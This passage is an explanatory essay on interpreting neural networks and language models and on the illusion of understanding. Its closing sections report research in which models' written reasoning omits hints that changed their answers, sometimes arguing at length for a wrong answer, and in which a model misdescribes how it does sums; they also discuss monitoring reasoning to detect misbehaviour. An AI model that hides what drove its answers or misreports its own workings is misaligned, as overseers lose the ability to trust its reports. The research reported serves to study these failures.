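Pressure towards economy is not enough to make a mechanism easy to follow, though. Wolfram also looked for the smallest grids of AND and XOR operations that compute the colour of one cell under rule 30, and these grids have no recognisable structure. A grid he engineered in the ordinary way from a formula is much larger but easy to follow. So people can follow the most economical solution only when it relies on a regularity they know or can learn. Addition modulo a prime has such a regularity, but a network can only memorise unrelated facts,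 such as which name goes with which telephone number.

A network's size has a less direct effect on whether people can follow its mechanism. The network with two layers of three units is far smaller than the one that adds modulo 113, yet its mechanism is harder to determine because so few observations constrain it. The circular method did explain less of the addition networks' output when they had more layers. It accounted for 84 to 92 percent of the variation in the scores in Nanda and colleagues' two-layer networks, compared with 95 percent in their main network. Explaining even the main network took them a great deal of manual work, and they expect larger models to use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

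## How much of large language models has been explained

The network that adds modulo 113 has one task, which its researchers could state exactly, but nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do. It can answer questions, translate, and write programs and poems. Researchers who study the inside of such a model, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, have to decide which behaviour to explain and which parts of the model to explain it with. They have changed their minds about the right parts more than once, and in late 2026 they were arguing over whether one of those changes had been a mistake.

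### Reading one neuron at a time

The obvious parts to start with are the units in a network's layers, which researchers call neurons. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each piece of text. Attention steps copy information from one piece's list to another's, and between these steps, layers of neurons work on each list separately. In most current models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the list, g and u. Its activation is

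a = S(g) × u

where S(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the running list, where w is a fixed list of weights. Since u can be negative, a neuron can either add w or subtract it. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles, and the two may do different jobs.

To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the texts or pictures that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This worked well in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, where some neurons respond to curves. According to *Curve Detectors*, these neurons together cover curves of every orientation, and any second function they have must be rare. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced how later neurons build on earlier ones. For example, neurons that detect curves combine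 to form a circle detector, and neurons that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues combine to form a dog-head detector. Someone who knows this can guess which parts of a photograph to cover to make the dog-head neuron respond less.

The method failed deeper in the network. One neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret in InceptionV1's last layer. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a very small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL by their most generous measure.

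### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for these mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many of them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. We can draw the two activations as a point on a page and give each concept a direction from the centre, 72 degrees from the next. To see how strongly a concept is present, we measure how far the point lies in that concept's direction:

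| What the input contains | Dog | Apple | Heart | Boat | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A dog and a heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When the input contains only a dog, "dog" gets the highest reading. If it also contains a heart, the two patterns add up to something that looks like a weak pattern for "apple", so the arrangement works only if few concepts occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons can hold a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so there is much less confusion between concepts.

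Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. If the first neuron measures position from left to right, it is positive for dogs, apples and red things and negative for hearts and boats. These groups have no common theme. Each concept has its own direction on the page, but the neuron measures position along only one of the page's two axes.

### Separating the features with a second network

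If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions. Most have used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active parts. Given a list of activations x, it computes

f = max(0, Ex + b) and then x′ = Df + c

where E and D are tables of weights and b and c are lists of offsets. The list f is usually much longer than x, and each entry stands for one candidate feature. Training lowers

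(x − x′)² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f)

where the first term is the squared difference added up over the whole list. It rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second term rewards leaving most entries at zero. The number λ sets the balance between them.

In the example with five concepts, an autoencoder could take the five readings, subtract 0.31 from each and replace anything negative with zero. A dog alone then leaves only the "dog" entry above zero, so the autoencoder has separated "dog" from the other concepts. But a dog and a heart together still leave only the "apple" entry above zero.

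Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, as they did with neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the old image classifier and split some of its mixed neurons into simpler features. In the same year, Anthropic reported finding millions of features in one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them, described in Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This is better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

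Closer study revealed problems with this method. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to religion or awe. Different teams that mapped the same model found different features. The autoencoder's rebuilt activations x′ also never match x exactly, and the difference remains unexplained. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that much of what goes on in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

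Explaining a model's answer requires knowing how its features act on one another, not just which features it has. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that mapping a model's representations did not explain all of its calculations.

### Tracing one answer

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They first trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, built from features that read the running list and predict what the neurons would add to it. They then ran the substitute on one prompt and drew an attribution graph. Each point is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. Most of these contributions were very small, so a program removed the weak arrows, and the researchers grouped the remaining features by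 hand.

One prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Haiku answers "Austin", which it might simply have memorised as a fact about Dallas. The graph shows a route with an intermediate step:

1. "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the naming features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".
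4. These raise the score of "Austin" as the next word.

A weaker arrow leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model also uses an association that bypasses Texas.

If this account is right, changing the model's features should change its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Emmanuel Ameisen, another member of the Anthropic team, said on O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that the researchers also test their guesses by switching off parts of the model, as Nanda and colleagues did with the addition network. He added that models produce text one piece at a time but often settle on words well before they reach them.

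Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because researchers tend to try short prompts with a clear right answer.

The graphs leave out a good deal. They take the attention steps as given, so they show which information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it. Anything the substitute fails to reproduce appears as an unlabeled error. The substitute may also reach the same result as the model by a different route, so the interventions on the original model are an important check. Each graph describes only one prompt, so a question about Denver needs a new graph, although anyone who understood the first would expect the new one to include Colorado.

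Haiku uses the idea of Texas to reach its answer but never writes it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argued that language models have a shared workspace of representations that the models can put into words. If intermediate ideas like Texas usually pass through such a workspace, researchers could look for them there instead of searching millions of features. They would still miss any step that can't be put into words.

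### Training networks to have few connections

Anthropic's researchers tried to untangle a finished model, whereas OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes language models trained to be less tangled from the start. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero, so each neuron ends up with few connections. For a given task, the researchers then removed every part they could without spoiling the result. The remaining circuits are small enough to draw, and readers can browse them on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

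One circuit closes quotation marks in Python code, where a piece of text must close with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to both types. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This is a complete explanation of how the circuit chooses the closing mark.

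Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth of the brackets by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for everything else, and the circuit outputs two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten pieces of text give an average of 0.2, so the circuit correctly outputs two. Two among forty give only 0.05, so it would wrongly output one. OpenAI's researchers predicted this kind of failure on long lists from the mechanism, then confirmed it. People can predict it without running the network, as de Regt's test requires.

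For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits easier to follow but makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve this tradeoff, but the researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits legible. The most capable language models have many thousands of times as many. The results so far fit Wolfram's expectation about what is lost by requiring solutions to be understandable, but they come from one method that was still new.

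### Whether single neurons were readable all along

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 15, 2026) that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition. He helped find that evidence and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

His first example is the neuron that responds to cats' faces and cars. He looked at the old pictures again for a single thing it might be detecting and saw a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it correctly predicts the neuron's response to pictures that are neither.

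Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron comes to respond to more things during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings from web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found more words containing "pr".

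He blames faults in InceptionV1's design and weak tools for making the network's last layer hard to interpret. After he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, he judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition implies that they should have combined unrelated things. This is his most direct evidence against superposition, though it covers only image classifiers.

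His figures for language models come from preliminary audits:

| Model and date | Finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |

He adds that models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

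A sample of 500 should be accurate to within about four percentage points, so chance can't account for the increase from 1.7 to 90 percent for GPT-2 XL. But the two projects used different criteria. In 2023, a neuron counted only if a written explanation predicted its activity well enough, whereas in 2026 it only had to have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions to the essay, therefore denies that the increase was like for like. Cammarata himself warns that the share depends on how weak an activation is counted and on what is regarded as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

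IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports two criticisms from Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Almost any collection has a theme if the definition is loose enough, so we need to know how well a description predicts activations that weren't used to write it.

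A technical paper that followed on November 10 provides such tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model. Cammarata is among them, and all of them work at Goodfire. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model then used only the descriptions:

- It could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text 95 percent of the time.
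- It guessed a neuron's strong activations word by word. Switching a neuron off makes the model predict text less well, and putting the guessed activations in its place undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion pieces of text.

A description as vague as "something about Colorado" would probably pass the first test. The second is much harder and concerns what the neuron contributes to the model as well as what activates it.

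Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by 2.9 percent. Most of what a neuron contributes therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are the ones people can describe best. This answers part of the complaint about ignoring weak activations. But the loss is an average over a lot of ordinary text, so a small rise could hide serious damage to a rare ability. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

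More independent support came from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's running list instead of what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", which is the name of a Gospel and part of the program's name, John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

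They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons in a form that people can still interpret.

Nanda's other criticism still applies despite these results. He told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects might do something different when it is active with another neuron, such as one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, so nobody can check them all. The small share of unexplained neurons could also matter. If 3 percent of neurons are unexplained and they are scattered at random, a behaviour that depends on 50 neurons has about a 78 percent chance of involving at least one unexplained neuron.

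### Whether mechanisms are the right thing to look for

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers are working at the wrong level. They compare AI models with weather systems and brains, whose large-scale behaviour people study without following every part. They doubt that anyone could compress the mechanisms of a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person can grasp, and they list a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. They recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across the whole network that accompany an idea such as honesty and then adjusting those patterns directly.

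The argument about length is convincing against a complete account of a model, but less so against an account of why Haiku says "Austin", which fits in four lines. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* responds to general pessimism by pointing to the circuits researchers have already found. Cammarata goes further and suggests that the whole network may be easier to understand than selected parts, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He calls the broader hope that this might be most of what people need "highly speculative", which seems right.

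Top-down work also has difficulties, because it usually assumes that an idea is one straight direction in the network's activity. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model of a car in a valley in which this assumption fails. When researchers moved the model's activity in a straight line from one position of the car to another, the output became garbled on the way, or the car suddenly appeared somewhere else. An idea such as honesty may not follow a straight line either. Superposition and sparse autoencoders also rely on straight directions, so this finding counts against both top-down and bottom-up work.

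Google DeepMind researchers raised a more practical doubt in March 2025, when they reported negative results with sparse autoencoders. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of request missing from those examples. Detectors built from an autoencoder's features did worse on these new kinds. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year it set out a more pragmatic plan to choose concrete problems, measure progress on them, and use the simplest method that works, whether or not it reveals a mechanism.

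In a similar result, *AxBench* found that simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering a model towards a concept. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a later paper responding that autoencoders can outperform the simple methods.

These results show that features are a poor tool for finding something researchers can already define and label. A probe for harmful intent needs examples of it. Similarly, a probe can't be used to discover that a model uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin unless someone thinks to look for Texas. The negative results leave open whether autoencoders help people discover what they did not expect, which is often the purpose of an explanation. DeepMind has also continued to publish features, including Gemma Scope 2, a large collection for the Gemma 3 models.

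Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still found features that looked plausible by the usual overall scores. This finding is awkward for the field. One possible reason for it is that the features reflect structure already in the text. Every "dog" in the input starts as the same list of numbers, and random layers scramble that list but keep it different from the one for "boat". An autoencoder can then find a "dog" feature even though the network does nothing useful with that information.

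The experiment shows that a feature with a sensible label may reflect patterns in English and nothing about the model. It doesn't show that all features are artefacts, and the same researchers say that some features of trained models clearly do result from learning. Anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should therefore try the same method on an untrained network. Interventions are a further safeguard, because a network with random weights can't answer the question about Dallas, so no swap of features could change its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

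Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubted in October 2024 that people would ever be able to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for what he called fundamental reasons. His alternative, quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, is to break the process by which an AI reaches its answers into parts that people can interpret. OpenAI's sparse networks are a small step in that direction, because their designers made legibility part of the training.

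### Which behaviours people can explain

No large language model as a whole meets Wolfram's standard, that people can reason ahead about a system and tell a story about what it does, but some behaviours come close. Besides tracing how Haiku names the capital of Texas, Lindsey and colleagues traced how it adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, while another uses the 6 and 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. A person who knows this can predict that damaging the second group should produce answers that are nearly right but end in the wrong digit.

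They also traced how Haiku produced a rhyme. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

| Behaviour | What people can reason out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation in a sparse network | Which mark comes next, and why | Hardly anything, but the network is small and OpenAI built it to be legible |
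| Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas | What happens if Texas becomes California | Why attention moves the information, and how much the direct route contributes |
| Adding two-digit numbers | What kind of mistake to expect from damage to one route | How training produced the two routes |
| Ending a line with a rhyme | That removing the planned word changes the line | Why the model planned "rabbit", and how it chose the other words |
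| Keeping up a long conversation | Very little | Most of the mechanism |

The first behaviour passes. The next three pass in part. Each has a short explanation whose predictions have come true, but the explanation covers only a few prompts in one model and omits some of the steps. There is no explanation of a long conversation to test. According to *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, nobody can say with line-by-line precision how Claude wrote its latest sentence.

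Behaviours that people worry about, such as deception, are also hard to locate in a model. Cammarata suspects that the word "deception" is too coarse and that researchers will have to find the smaller parts that combine to produce it. A neuron with a clear label might be one of those parts, but researchers could not tell that from its label.

Readable neurons would make such work easier but would not complete it. At one minute per description, a person working eight hours a day would need 640 days to read about every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards. The reader would then know roughly when each neuron is active, but would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Tigges and colleagues tested whether a description predicts the activity of one neuron. Testing whether a person who has read the descriptions can predict the model's answer would require a different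 experiment.

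## Telling real understanding from the feeling of it

Someone who had spent 640 days reading a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL would probably feel that they understood the model, but we should not take their word for it. People often feel they understand much simpler things, such as zips, until someone asks them to explain how one works.

### Zips and can openers

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported this effect in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants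 rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

General overconfidence can't account for this, because ratings fell much less when people had to name capital cities, retell film plots or describe how to cook pasta. People can easily check whether they know the capital of Peru, since the name either comes to mind or doesn't. With a zip, they can picture the slider and the teeth and may mistake the picture for an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion was strongest for things whose mechanism people can see. If this also holds for software, publishing a network's weights and drawing diagrams of its parts could make people feel they understand it better than they do.

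*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion may also arise when people who can operate a device answer a question about its mechanism as if it were about its use. "How does this work?" can be a question about either. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker may ask it and want to know only which buttons to press. The same confusion is easy to make about language models, because millions of people know how to get a good answer from a chatbot.

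People also mistake experts' understanding for their own. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes an experiment in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher if they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to obtain. News that a laboratory has traced a model's reasoning might have a similar effect on readers who have never seen the trace. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI systems make other people's knowledge easier to access.

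Part of the fall in ratings could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the average when people repeat them. But this should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it can't easily explain why the average falls. When Wilson repeated the procedure after a week, explaining devices lowered the ratings again, and by more than the first time. Explaining some devices also lowered people's ratings for similar devices they had not explained. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers (2023) found that ratings fell even when people only copied out an explanation, though by less. So some of the drop may come from being reminded what a full explanation looks like.

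These experiments are mostly about ordinary people and household objects, but *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be affected too. As one remedy, Heck (2026) recommends in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that researchers publish their predictions before they collect the data. If a prediction fails, they can't easily persuade themselves that they had expected the result all along.

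### Three ways to test understanding

We can test a person's understanding of a computational system in much the same way, by asking for predictions. In forward simulation, the person sees an explanation and then predicts what the system will do with new inputs. But if a system answers 95 percent of questions correctly, anyone who knows the answers can predict its output 95 percent of the time without knowing how it works. So researchers need to include questions the system gets wrong and a comparison group that sees no explanation. If that group predicts 90 percent of the outputs and people with the explanation predict 93 percent, the explanation has removed only 30 percent of the errors.

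Researchers can also change something and ask a person to predict what will happen. Someone who believes that a classifier recognises boats by their hulls should expect it to still label an image "boat" after researchers replace the water with grass. If the label changes to "barn", the person was wrong, even if they had predicted every earlier label correctly. This test is harder to pass by learning which things usually occur together, because the change separates them.

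Finally, people can try to spot the system's mistakes. They often want an explanation for this purpose, but they can again succeed by knowing the subject without understanding the system. An estate agent will notice an absurd house price whichever model produced it. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare estate agents who see the explanation with those who see only the price.

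Asking people whether an explanation was good is easier than running these tests, but it doesn't replace them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared several explanation methods and found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate a model's behaviour.

### Highlights that survive a scrambled network

In the 2010s, researchers often explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the result. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score S for a label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The resulting map is ∂S/∂x, the gradient of the score with respect to the picture x. Other methods modify this calculation to make the map clearer. When a map highlights a bird in a picture labelled "bird",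 people naturally conclude that the network used the bird to choose the label.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, starting at the output. This eventually removed everything the network had learned, so an explanation of its original behaviour should have changed completely. Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM did change. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, did not change however much of the network they randomised. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, also failed the test.

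A network with two input pixels shows how a saliency map can look right for the wrong reason. Suppose the network's score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, the first pixel has brightness 5, and the second is black, with brightness 0. Some methods roughly multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, which gives 15 and 0, so the map highlights the first pixel. If we change the weights to −4 and 1, the values become −20 and 0. Many displays ignore the minus sign, so they still highlight only the first pixel. A black pixel always gets 0, so the map partly reproduces the picture whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found this in real networks too. After they scrambled the weights in several blocks, maps of this type still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

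They also shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. On new pictures, the networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which would look plausible to a person. An edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced very similar pictures.

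*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the scrambling test's result depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains one object on a blank background, even a map from a random network has little else to highlight. The study used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its maps highlighted the right object for each network and looked different for a random one. This weakens the general case against the method, but someone looking at a single map still can't tell whether it reflects the network or just the picture.

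According to 72news.ru, the 2018 results led Been Kim, one of the researchers, to an inner crisis. She then gave up on describing whole networks and tried to pass on part of what they had learned, which led to her work with AlphaZero and the grandmasters. Other researchers now build the explanation into the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show how much each image patch contributes, and reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were random. Researchers working on language models have largely moved from highlighting the input to tracing and changing features. Scrambling the weights is still a useful first check, as is training sparse autoencoders on random networks.

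### Simple models and expensive bathrooms

Even a completely accurate explanation may not help the people who see it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two factors, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Half of the participants given each version saw the weights and half did not. The two versions gave the same rounded prices for almost all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

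| What participants tried to do | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Guess what the model would predict | Best with two factors and visible weights, worst with eight factors and visible weights |
| Follow the model on ordinary apartments | No clear difference between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one |
| Correct the model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms | Worse when the weights were visible |

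Most surprisingly, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw none, even though the reason it was too high was in front of them. Both versions added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so two extra bathrooms raised the price of a one-bedroom apartment by $700,000.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high, in case New York's prices had confused people, and got similar results. They suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared.

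The participants were members of the public recruited online, so a professional valuer might have done better. But the experiments show that passing one test of understanding doesn't guarantee passing another. People with the simple, visible model were the best at predicting its prices but no better at noticing when a price made no sense, which required thinking about what the model left out.

### Explanations from language models

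People now get many of their explanations from language models, which write them in fluent English. Most of these explain why an answer is supposed to be right rather than how the model found it. Two studies published in 2025 tested whether such explanations help people recognise wrong answers.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. An explanation can therefore help people when its flaws are visible, but a smooth explanation has no obvious flaws for them to notice.

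Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express as much doubt as the models' internal probabilities implied, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are several generations old and made more mistakes than current ones, but the effect of length comes from how people read explanations, so it may well still hold with newer models.

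Neither study tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. An earlier one, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) by Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested this with questions such as "Can eagles fly?" If a model answers yes and explains that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader. Chen and colleagues found that the explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that the ones people found plausible were no better. So training a model to write explanations that people like would not necessarily make them more informative.

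### Explaining an answer and explaining how the system got it

The penguin case suggests that a sound explanation of an answer may contain nothing true about the system that gave it. The Wolfram|Alpha steps discussed earlier are a deliberate example. Wolfram says they are meant for students and do not describe the program's own method.

The integral of x·eˣ is (x − 1)·eˣ plus a constant. A student would find this using integration by parts. A program could instead assume that the answer has the form (ax + b)·eˣ and differentiate it to get (ax + a + b)·eˣ, which equals x·eˣ if a is 1 and b is −1. A student who is shown only integration by parts still has a valid reason for the answer and can check the answer by differentiating. This explanation is inadequate only if the student wants to know how the program works, for example to guess which integrals it can't solve.

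Wolfram|Alpha's engineers chose to show a different method from the one it uses. Language models do something similar without anyone having planned it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and also asked the model how it had done the sum. It described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. It did not mention the two routes the researchers had found inside it. They suggested that the model learned to explain sums from texts written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them during training.

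The model's explanation correctly shows why the answer is 95, but someone who took it as a description of how the model works would expect the wrong kinds of mistake. They would expect errors like 85, which a child gets by forgetting to carry the 1. If the model's last-digit route fails while its estimate still works, the result should instead be close to 95 but end in the wrong digit, such as 94 or 96.

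### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning is complete.

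Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another put the answer in hidden data about the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

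Another experiment trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed argument for the wrong answer instead.

Written reasoning can still be informative despite these results. A model can follow a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used more complicated clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model could use a clue only by working through several steps, its written reasoning almost always showed that it had used the clue. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) tested a wider range of models and tasks,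 and found that reading a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than looking only at its actions and answers. Longer reasoning generally made detection easier.

By late 2026 newer models had replaced the two that Chen and colleagues compared, so the figures of 25 and 39 percent may no longer be typical. Even with newer models, researchers can use this method only to check whether the reasoning mentions a hint they planted, so they can't find out whether the reasoning omits an influence that nobody thought of.

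### When a reconstruction is enough

A reconstructed explanation, written by a person or by the system itself, accounts for a result without following how the system reached it. It is enough when people want to know whether the result is right and can check the reasons themselves. If a language model finds a proof by an obscure route and then writes it up clearly, a mathematician needs only the clear version to check it.

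An explanation can mislead people who use it to predict the system's next answer or to find out what influenced this one, and checking the reasons it gives doesn't always help. Suppose an employer asks a model to choose between two applicants, and it recommends the first, with the explanation that she has managed a larger team. This may be true and a sensible reason to hire her. But the second applicant has two more years of experience, and the model could have given that as the reason if it had recommended him. Every statement in either explanation would be correct, even if the applicants' names had determined the choice. The employer can find this out only by swapping the names and asking again.

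## Whether a system must be understood before it is relied on

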